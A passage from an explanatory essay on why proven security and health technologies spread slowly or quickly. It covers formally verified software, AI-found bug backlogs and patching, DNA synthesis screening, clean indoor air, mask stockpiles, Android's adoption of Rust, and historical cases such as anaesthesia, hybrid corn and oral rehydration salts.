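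Verification works very well on the code it covers, but it does not make a whole system safe, so a buyer who hears that a product is "formally verified" may expect too much.

### Why so few projects followed

Large programs are disproportionately hard to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines two studies to suggest that the effort grows with the square of a program's length:

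E = P × (n/L)²

If the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of its length, and seL4 took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, then a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years, although a 2008 estimate put the labour of writing it at only 7,500. This scaling also limits how much AI can help, because making proof work 100 times faster would let the same team verify a program only ten times as long in the same time.

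This rule rests on very little data, mostly from seL4. A program that divides cleanly into independent parts should take much less work to verify. Ten separate pieces of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years in total instead of 2,000, but even 200 is a lot for a library that volunteers maintain.

Proofs need maintenance because changing the code can break them even when the new code is correct. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts", and his company, Cryspen, rechecks all its proofs before accepting any change to its verified libraries. A project that adds features every week would have to do this maintenance just as often.

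Few programmers can formally verify software. Even Dafny, a programming language designed to make verification easier, often requires users to write logical annotations, and most developers have never learned the necessary logic. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a well-supported attempt to verify Rust's standard library. People wrote contracts by hand to state what each function needs and guarantees. Progress levelled off around October 2025, when the contracts covered only a small fraction of the library's tens of thousands of functions. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, then built a tool to generate many of the checks automatically.

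For many programs, nobody has written down what correct behaviour would be. The Python programming language has a manual, but *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that it leaves many odd cases unclear, so in practice Python is whatever its main implementation does. COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use, exists in many incompatible versions. When researchers tried to define it precisely in the 1990s, they covered about 40% of it. Specifications written by experts can also be wrong. A 2024 paper found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an AWS encryption library.

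Buyers have trouble seeing the benefit of verified software, since its main advantage is that certain failures never happen. The label "formally verified" is also vague. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using it and name the properties they have proved. He is optimistic about the technique but says the label gives him little confidence in a system, and an ordinary buyer is in a worse position to judge.

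Verified software may have few users even if developers value its proofs, because switching to it can have practical drawbacks. miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that took ten years to develop, has far fewer users than the unverified OpenSSL. Developers may not have appreciated the proofs, but they would also have to rewrite applications built for OpenSSL, because the two libraries offer different functions. The verified compiler CompCert can produce slower programs than ordinary compilers do, so some developers who understand its advantages may still reject it.

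Software suppliers also rarely pay for the harm their bugs cause, and open-source licences usually disclaim all responsibility. Maintainers who verified a popular library would bear most of the cost, while all its users would share the benefit. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act should change some of these incentives by making manufacturers check the components they build into products. OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, is developing standard attestations to help companies show that they have done so. But the law does not require formal proofs, so companies can rely on ordinary tests and reviews.

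### What AI proved in October 2026

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude proved security properties of code from 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each fuzz test already defines what counts as a failure, so Anthropic and Theorem turned those definitions into specifications instead of inventing new ones for every library. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

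EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on Linux with a RISC-V processor.

These properties are much weaker than those proved for seL4. A compression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would satisfy them. Anthropic's result is also restricted to RISC-V processors, which most ordinary computers don't use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more common and have instructions that are harder to model. That proof came eight days after Anthropic's result, so the restriction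 to RISC-V may not last long.

The saving in labour is still enormous. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title, though Keles puts it at a billion. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This figure exaggerates the saving, because machine-written proofs are probably much longer than they need to be. But a team of people could not have done similar work in a few weeks.

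### AI-written specifications

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for AI because the checker rejects every invalid proof. A model can make any number of mistakes before it produces a valid proof, and people can accept that proof without trusting the model, as long as they trust the checker.

No comparable check exists for specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool translated the claim into Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated claim was provable even though the original was false.

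In another study, an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements that Lean accepted 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% preserved the original meaning. Models have similar trouble describing real software. When researchers asked for formal descriptions of existing systems, the leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. One description of a database component closely followed a published paper and had little to do with the program.

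Testing can catch many of these errors. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents translate functions from Python's main implementation into Lean and run each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. The agents tried to prove things only after this testing, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the total, and the effort had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory. This method shows that a description matches the program, but people still have to decide whether the program does what it should.

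### Do users get the verified versions?

Claude also patched some of the bugs it found during the proof project. It is unclear how many of those patches the libraries' maintainers have merged, or whether anyone runs the verified versions.

Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes. Nobody has to adopt anything in those cases, since the source code is already in use. The proof doesn't make that code safer, but it may save security researchers from looking for crashes that cannot happen. Where Claude had to fix a bug, users benefit only after maintainers accept the change and the new version reaches them.

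Ordinary bug reports give some idea of how long this takes. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws found by one Anthropic model by May 2026 and had merged 97 fixes, or 6%, though some reports were probably too recent to expect a fix. Checking flaws before reporting them is also slow. Anthropic says in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it has found over 29,000 possible flaws but has had time to review only about 6,000. Wolf and Cochran (2026) write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

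A machine-checked proof could spare maintainers some of this work, because nobody needs to read it line by line. They would still have to review the code change and decide whether they want it. People had found two serious memory bugs, 16 years apart, in a part of Linux that reads data from video devices. The company Runtime Verification used AI to rewrite that part in Rust and verify the new version, but it sent the Linux maintainers a reviewed series of three patches.

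### Which obstacles need a model of people?

A science-only AI could write the proofs and repair them after each code change, which would reduce the cost of upkeep and the need for scarce experts.

Some software is easier to specify than other software. Almost nobody wants a program to corrupt its own memory, so an AI can work to prevent this without knowing who will use the program or why. Doing so is valuable, since memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities. Cryptography has published mathematical standards that an AI could follow. But a program that decides who qualifies for a government benefit is harder to specify, because its correct behavior depends on what lawmakers meant and how officials handle unusual cases. Keles compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seats, since engineers can define what a good engine does but have no formula for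 a comfortable seat.

Part of the integration problem is technical. An AI could make a verified library as fast as the one it replaces and give it the same functions, so that no application needed rewriting. This would remove the clearest obstacle that miTLS faced. Organisations that run power or water systems might still refuse to install it, because they are often reluctant to install even critical security patches. Someone would have to convince them that the replacement is safe.

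Low demand looks like the obstacle that an AI would most need a model of people to overcome, but less demand is needed when proofs are easy to produce. A maintainer who would never spend two years on a proof might accept one that takes no effort and runs automatically. Kleppmann adds that developers now have their own reason to want proofs, because AI writes so much code that people struggle to review it all. If he is right, verification could spread among developers without anyone promoting it.

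Keles thinks that AI has already made formal verification mainstream, and names leading developers at several AI companies who now discuss it. Their interest is a good sign, but it doesn't mean that millions of people are running verified software. He also guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, while the number of experts who used to examine such claims has not grown to match. Buyers could end up with more proofs but less idea of which ones matter. Governments could help by making suppliers liable for the kinds of bug that proofs can now rule out, but a science-only AI could not argue for such a law to legislators.

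## Why do known security and biosecurity fixes go unused?

Organisations often leave a security flaw open for months after a free fix comes out, even when they know that criminals are exploiting it. Pandemic protections such as air filters and reusable masks are old technology too, yet few offices or households had either ready in 2020. The engineering is finished in most of these cases, so the delay must have another cause, often that the person who would pay for the fix is not the person it would protect.

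### Who pays and who benefits

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Suppose an online shop's website has a flaw that would cost $50,000 to fix. Without the fix, there is a 10% chance that hackers break in, which would cost the shop $200,000 and its customers $1.8 million.

| | Shop alone | Shop and customers together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss that the fix prevents | $20,000 | $200,000 |
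| Cost of the fix | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Net result | −$30,000 | +$150,000 |

Explaining the danger better wouldn't change the shop's decision, because it has already done the sums correctly. The shop would decide differently if a law made it pay for just over a sixth of its customers' losses, or if it could make the fix for less than $20,000. Passing the law would require politicians' support, but an AI that knew only about software might find the cheaper fix.

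A public good is something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. Free software is an example. If a flaw in a free software library costs 10,000 companies $100 a year each, a $20,000 repair would save them $1 million a year in total. But a company that paid for the whole repair would save only $100 a year itself, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

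The programming language PHP is in roughly this position. It runs about 71% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, but the foundation that maintains it has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. In 2024 researchers found bugs in PHP that nobody seemed able to exploit, so they went unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how the security company Calif, with some help from AI, turned them into working attacks in 2026.

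The foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it released them publicly on 21 October. No wave of mass hacking followed, but millions of websites and servers were still unpatched at the end of the month. Some of their owners had to move to a newer version of PHP before they could install the fixes, because version 8.1 and anything older no longer get updates (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*).

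### How quickly organisations patch known flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have used. It had about 1,800 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. The telecoms company Verizon looks at how organisations deal with these flaws in its annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the main results:

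| | Previous year | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of listed flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the figures got worse before AI began finding flaws in large numbers. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws.

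Organisations were patching more than before, but the number of flaws to patch grew faster. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, which counts each occurrence of a listed flaw separately. Qualys found 527 million occurrences, up 78% from 296 million a year earlier. Four weeks after a flaw joined the list, 35% of its occurrences were still open, compared with 27% the year before. Organisations therefore closed about 343 million within four weeks, up 59% from 216 million.

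About 9% of occurrences stayed open with no prospect of a fix. Qualys sells patching software and recommends more automation, so it has an interest in presenting the problem this way. Still, its data suggest that many organisations already accept that they should patch but don't have enough people to do it, so more persuasion would achieve little.

*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that in June 2026 CISA gave civilian government agencies three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws. The usual deadline for a listed flaw had been 14 to 21 days, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). Agencies now have 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to fix less dangerous flaws. They determine the deadline by checking whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw,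 whether the attack can be automated and how much control it gives the attacker. The directive doesn't bind companies, which run most of the world's vulnerable software.

### The long tail of Log4Shell

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could send a program a piece of text that, when recorded, made the program fetch and run the attacker's code. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation released a fix in December 2021, and the flaw was front-page news around the world.

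In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. One federal department had already spent 33,000 hours on its response. Much of the difficulty was finding the copies, because other companies had built Log4j into their products and few organisations had a list of every component they ran.

Three years after Log4j was fixed, 13% of its downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype, which runs the main public store of Java components. The safe versions were free, so cost cannot explain those downloads. A program's build instructions often name a specific version of a library, and the computer keeps fetching that version until somebody edits them. Probably very few of the developers responsible had weighed the risk and accepted it. Software can find and update old components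 without understanding anyone's motives, so a science-only AI could do a lot about this kind of neglect if someone gave it access to the system.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

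| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude identified a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. But the number of reports without a fix tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers fixed roughly 100 flaws a month, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports.

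The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some are probably mistaken, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic does not count how many people have installed the fixes.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, several schemes that paid people to report bugs, including one for the widely used program curl, have closed because of the backlog.

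Organisations that repaired their own code were much faster than open-source projects. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Businesses using another Claude model on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to ownership, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. The comparison between businesses and open-source maintainers is rough because they were fixing different flaws, but the difference makes economic sense, since a business that repairs its own code gets much of the benefit and its engineers can approve the change themselves.

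A better AI could write more of the patches. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Fixing flaws is a technical skill, so a science-only AI could acquire it. As with verified code, maintainers would still have to accept each change.

### Basic precautions and hasty patches

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. Such practice includes closing unused access points and withdrawing forgotten passwords and keys. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap"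 for leaving British organisations exposed.

The agency can only count attacks that somebody noticed, and it says that current AI tools are easy to detect. Stealthier attacks may exploit less familiar weaknesses. A week later, the agency warned of a further jump in AI ability after two models completed the hardest simulated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency now advises connecting fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours.

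Patching within hours is also risky. A security executive told Reuters that emergency patches often go into important systems without full testing (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes failures that same month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA).

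The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after staff patched them against the PHP flaws. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or that hackers caused them.

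An organisation that delays a patch may be making a sensible choice. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%. If a rushed patch has a 2% chance of stopping a hospital's computers, installing every patch immediately could easily do more harm than hackers would. Waiting a week also gives other organisations time to discover the bad patches, though this only works if some of them install patches sooner. Better automated testing is an engineering problem, and it would reduce the risk for everyone.

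### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Screening is meant to stop anyone from ordering the ingredients of a biological weapon this way. The company compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is, and has an expert review anything suspicious.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which the group estimates have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, have voluntarily screened orders since 2009. Two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, offer free screening software. Even with free software, a company that screens has to pay experts to investigate alerts and may annoy legitimate customers with questions and delays. Its screening protects everyone in the world, including competitors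 that can avoid these problems by not screening.

Governments could remove that advantage by making every company screen, but have been slow to do so. In 2024 the United States adopted a framework that would have made researchers with federal funding buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no American federal law required every DNA supplier to screen. Britain had voluntary guidance, and the European Commission had proposed a law in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory.

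Nobody can measure how many attacks screening has prevented, because attempts are so rare, but researchers can test whether the software recognises dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that existing tools missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team worked with the tools' developers on an update before publishing, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A few specialist groups were able to improve the software, but extending screening to the companies that don't do it needs legislation in many countries, since a buyer can order from abroad.

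### Cleaner indoor air

Many respiratory diseases spread through tiny particles that infected people breathe out. Fresh air dilutes the particles, filters catch them, and ultraviolet light can make the microbes inside them harmless. The Wells–Riley equation estimates the chance that someone in a shared room becomes infected:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

I is the number of infectious people in the room, q is the rate at which each releases infectious doses, p is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t is the time in hours, and Q is the flow of clean air. If the risk starts at 10%, doubling the flow of clean air reduces it to 5.1%, and quadrupling it reduces the risk to 2.6%. The equation assumes the air is well mixed, so it underestimates the risk to someone talking face to face with an infected person.

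Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength than the light from the ultraviolet lamps hospitals have used for decades. It kills microbes but hardly penetrates the dead outer layer of human skin, so lamps that emit it can stay on while people are in the room. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues tested five of these lamps in a room-sized chamber where ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. The lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4%, equivalent to replacing the air another 184 times an hour, while staying within American exposure limits for skin.

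Evidence from real buildings is much weaker. In a 2025 trial, Shoubridge and colleagues installed a related kind of ultraviolet unit in Australian care homes and found no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections on the trial's main measure. Residents may have infected each other at close range, or in rooms without a unit. The lamps also produce small amounts of ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms still need ventilation.

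Far-ultraviolet lamps remain rare, partly because of reasonable doubts about their benefit. Filters and ventilation are much better established, yet many buildings have too little of either. A landlord who improves the air pays for the equipment and electricity, while tenants, visitors and everyone they might later infect share the benefit. Tenants can't see whether the air is clean, so few will pay extra rent for it. ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but building owners can ignore it unless a government makes it law.

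Engineering could help with both problems. A cheap sensor that measured infection risk would let tenants compare buildings, and a quieter filter that used less electricity would cost landlords less. But neither device would give landlords a reason to protect people who never enter their buildings.

### Stocks of protective masks

An N95 respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95% of test particles. Reusable versions with replaceable filters can last for years. Laboratory tests of the filters are very reliable, but a mask's protection also depends on how well it fits and how consistently its owner wears it.

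The US government gave out 85 million N95 respirators from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never properly replaced them. In March 2020 officials said the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion it would need in a severe pandemic. Politicians in between could save money by not restocking, and most had left office before anyone noticed the shortage. Manufacturers had little reason to prepare either. The Texas company Prestige Ameritech hired workers and bought machines in 2009, then had to cut jobs when orders dried up.

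Masks also have to reach people and be worn. Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. Half of the villages received free masks, endorsements from local leaders and visits from promoters who reminded people in public to wear them. The share of people who wore a mask properly rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Text messages and payments to villages had no measurable additional effect.

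This is some of the best evidence that skilled persuasion can get people to use a finished technology. Still, most people in those villages went without a mask. The trial did not test a more comfortable mask, which might have helped as much as another promoter.

### Why Android's switch to safer languages worked

Memory errors happen when a program reads or writes a part of memory that it shouldn't. In C and C++, programmers have to prevent these errors themselves. The errors have caused about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in some large C and C++ programs, such as Google's Chrome browser, but they make up a much smaller share of flaws in software generally. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java check for memory errors automatically, before or while the program runs.

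Google began moving new Android code into memory-safe languages around 2019. That year, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. The share fell to 24% by 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities found per year fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most memory errors are in new code. For example, if programmers remove half of the remaining errors in old code every three years and new code adds none, an eighth of the original errors are left after nine years. The total doesn't fall if new code adds errors as fast as programmers remove them.

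Rust also made Google's own work easier. By late 2025 Android had about five million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, which it caught before release. Programmers rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them. These are Google's figures, and its teams did not choose a language at random, but the advantage is probably too large for differences between teams to explain all of it.

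Google paid for the switch to Rust, including training and new tools, and got much of the benefit, with fewer emergency patches and less programmer time spent on every change. By contrast, the online shop's fix in the earlier example cost more than it saved the shop. Google could also make the decision alone and apply it to one new component at a time. Phone buyers did not have to know what Rust was, although older phones missed out if their manufacturers had stopped updating them.

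Linux, the system at the core of Android, adopted Rust more slowly. Many maintainers each control part of its code, and some did not want to maintain code in a second language. A leader of the Rust effort resigned in 2024, complaining of "nontechnical nonsense". In December 2025, three years after Linux first accepted Rust, the maintainers agreed to stop calling Rust experimental. Google could use Rust in the rest of Android without waiting for them to agree.

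## Do much better technologies spread without persuasion?

Nobody had to campaign for Rust inside Google once it was saving programmers' time. An optimist would expect any sufficiently good invention to spread this way. If so, a science-only AI doesn't need to know about people, because those who would benefit from its designs will seek them out. People may still have to persuade each other, but users, sellers and installers will have their own reasons to do it.

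Economists who study diffusion are more doubtful. Fink and colleagues conclude from earlier research that a technically superior invention does not necessarily spread quickly, and they blame rigid institutions, missing infrastructure, inertia and misaligned incentives. Still, some inventions have spread very fast, and comparing them with equally good ones that stalled helps explain why.

### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

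*Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) compares two nineteenth-century medical advances. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton used ether to keep a patient quiet during an operation in Boston. Surgeons in Paris and London were using it by mid-December, and it had reached most regions of the world by June 1847. Morton had even tried to keep the ingredient secret so he could patent it, but a colleague recognised the smell.

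Infection was then the biggest killer of surgical patients. In 1867 Joseph Lister published evidence that cleaning hands, instruments and wounds with carbolic acid greatly reduced infections and deaths. Twenty years later, surgeons at the hospital where Morton had demonstrated ether soaked their instruments in the acid but barely washed their hands. Lister's methods took about a generation to become routine.

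Gawande considers several explanations and rejects most of them. Surgeons had a financial reason to adopt both methods, since living patients were more likely to pay. Both methods also seemed implausible at first and were fiddly to use. But pain was obvious and ether stopped it at once, whereas germs were invisible and infections appeared well after the operation. Ether also made surgeons' work easier, while carbolic acid burned their hands.

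This explanation was made after the fact, but the comparison is fairly clean because the same profession made both decisions, about 20 years apart. A chemist could have helped by finding a gentler antiseptic, but surgeons changed their habits only after some German colleagues began to see themselves as scientists and young doctors who had trained in Germany brought the new standards home.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa and Alabama

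In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches studied why farmers in some American states adopted hybrid seed later and more slowly than others. His summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), reports that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere. Yet hybrids covered a tenth of the corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936 and did not reach that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia until after 1948.

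Most of that delay came from supplying suitable seed, not from farmers' reluctance. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Griliches ranked areas by when they reached the 10% level and by when hybrids first clearly outperformed the old varieties there. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most.

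Once good seed was available, farmers switched fastest where they had most to gain. For example, a 20% improvement in corn yield adds ten bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only four on land that yields 20. A farm with 60 acres of the better land would gain 600 bushels, while one with 15 acres of the poorer land would gain 60. Griliches found that yield per acre and acres per farm explained much of why some areas switched faster than others. In the dry west of Kansas and Nebraska, where hybrids often weren't profitable, their share levelled off at 30 to 60%.

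Farmers doubted the new seed at first, and almost none planted all their corn land with it in the first year. They could test it on a small plot and compare the harvests. Sociologists had explained early and late adoption by personality, education and social status. Griliches accepted that these traits might determine which farmers adopted first, but thought their effects mostly cancelled out across whole regions. He also admitted that poor people and poor corn land usually went together, which makes the effects of poverty and poor land hard to separate.

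### Rooftop solar in Pakistan

Pakistan's solar boom looks like the optimist's best recent example, although nobody knows exactly how big it is. *Pakistan's Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW* (Bilal, 2026) puts rooftop capacity at almost 7 gigawatts (GW) in June 2026. The think tank Renewables First estimates total solar capacity at 51 GW by March, according to pv magazine (2026). The lower figure probably leaves out most systems that never send power to the grid.

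*The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026) compares several estimates of the country's solar capacity in June 2025. Satellite images suggested 27.5 GW, a survey of 5,300 households and businesses suggested 33 GW, and Chinese export records set an upper limit of 47 GW. Renewables First settled on 38 GW. On its figures, the share of Pakistan's electricity that came from solar panels owned by homes, farms and businesses rose from 10% to 28% in two years, and 18% of households had panels.

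Buyers wanted to save money. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, reports that grid electricity prices rose by 155% in three years while the price of solar panels fell by nearly half. The time a system takes to pay for itself is its cost divided by the yearly saving. If panels were the whole cost, halving their price would cut a 12-year payback to six years. The rise in electricity prices alone would cut it to 4.7 years, and both together to 2.4. Rosenow, in *Pakistan*, gives a similar figure of two to three years. On this calculation, the rise in grid electricity prices, which was outside inventors' control, mattered more than the fall in panel prices.

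The government did little to promote the boom, but it helped by exempting panels from import duties and sales tax until mid-2025, and by offering net metering, which let owners offset the power they bought with the surplus they exported. However, PV Tech's *Pakistan added 27GW of distributed solar in 2023-25 as consumers move off-grid* reports that net-metered systems are only a minority of the total. Installers taught themselves through YouTube and WhatsApp groups, and people bought panels after seeing their neighbours' bills fall. There was plenty of persuasion, but none of it came from the inventors of the solar panel.

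The boom hurt the electricity companies, whose fixed costs now fall on fewer customers. By December 2024 the government estimated that net metering had shifted $563 million in costs onto everyone else, according to the Payne Institute's *Pakistan’s Solar Surge*. In February 2026 the regulator replaced net metering with a less generous scheme. But it is hard to stop people from using power they make on their own roofs, and Jones and colleagues expect many owners to respond by buying batteries.

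### Why oral rehydration salts stalled

Severe diarrhoea kills by dehydration. Drinking plain water does little good because the gut fails to absorb it, but scientists discovered in the 1960s that sugar helps the gut absorb fluid. Researchers in Dhaka then gave 29 cholera patients a drink of sugar, salt and water, and all survived. In 1971 doctors used the drink in a refugee camp after intravenous fluids ran out, and 3.6% of the cholera patients died, compared with the usual 30%.

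Ten years after these discoveries, few people were using the treatment. It is hard to get a vomiting child to drink, and the diarrhoea continues even when the treatment is working. In 1980 the Bangladeshi nonprofit BRAC began sending workers from door to door. They eventually taught 12 million families to make the solution, and their pay depended on how much the mothers remembered. Gawande reports that almost 90% of Bangladeshi children with severe diarrhoea later received the solution and that child deaths from diarrhoea fell by more than 80% between 1980 and 2005. Vaccines, better food and cleaner water probably contributed to that fall.

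Teaching one generation about oral rehydration salts was not enough. *Maternal perception, barriers, and facilitators regarding oral rehydration salt solution* reports 2024 interviews with 31 mothers at a Dhaka hospital, most of whom thought that a child could receive the salts through breast milk.

Worldwide, nearly half of diarrhoea cases still go without oral rehydration salts. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024), researchers tested three explanations for this with more than 2,000 health care providers in India. They sent actors who said they had a two-year-old with diarrhoea. 28% of providers prescribed or supplied the salts when the actor expressed no preference, compared with 55% when the actor asked for them. On other visits, the researchers removed the provider's chance to profit from selling a different medicine, and in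 half of the towns they gave providers a six-week supply of salts.

Wagner and colleagues estimate that 42% of the underprescribing came from providers' mistaken belief that patients did not want the salts. Providers thought that only 18% of their patients wanted them, although in household surveys patients preferred them to any other treatment. Lack of stock explained 6% of the underprescribing and profit explained 5%, which leaves almost half unexplained. Profit's small share weakens the suggestion in *Assessing Community Pharmacists’ Management of Acute Diarrhea in Saudi Arabia* that pharmacists may neglect the salts because other drugs are more profitable, though profit could matter more in Saudi Arabia than in India.

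Money and supply matter more in some places. Our World in Data (2026) reports that fewer than 20% of children with diarrhoea in Chad and Cameroon received oral rehydration, compared with about 85% in Sierra Leone, where treatment for children is free.

### Conditions for spreading without a campaign

These cases suggest five conditions that help a technology spread when nobody is promoting it.

| Condition | Ether | Antisepsis | Hybrid corn in Iowa | Solar in Pakistan | Rehydration salts |
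|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adopter benefits | Yes, easier surgery | Little, and burned hands | Yes, bigger harvests | Yes, lower bills | The child does, the provider may not |
| The benefit shows quickly | Within minutes | No | At the first harvest | On the next bill | No, the diarrhoea continues |
| It needs no new infrastructure or permission | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, once local seed existed | Mostly | Yes |
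| People can try it cheaply | On one patient | On one patient | On a small plot | With a few panels | With one packet |
| It threatens nobody who could block it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but power companies had little control | Yes |

Antisepsis and rehydration salts met the last three conditions but still stalled, so those three are not enough. They may still be necessary, as the trouble with reactors suggests. A buyer needs a licence and cannot try a reactor on a small scale first. We cannot judge from five famous cases how much weight each condition deserves.

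### How well do Rogers's attributes predict adoption?

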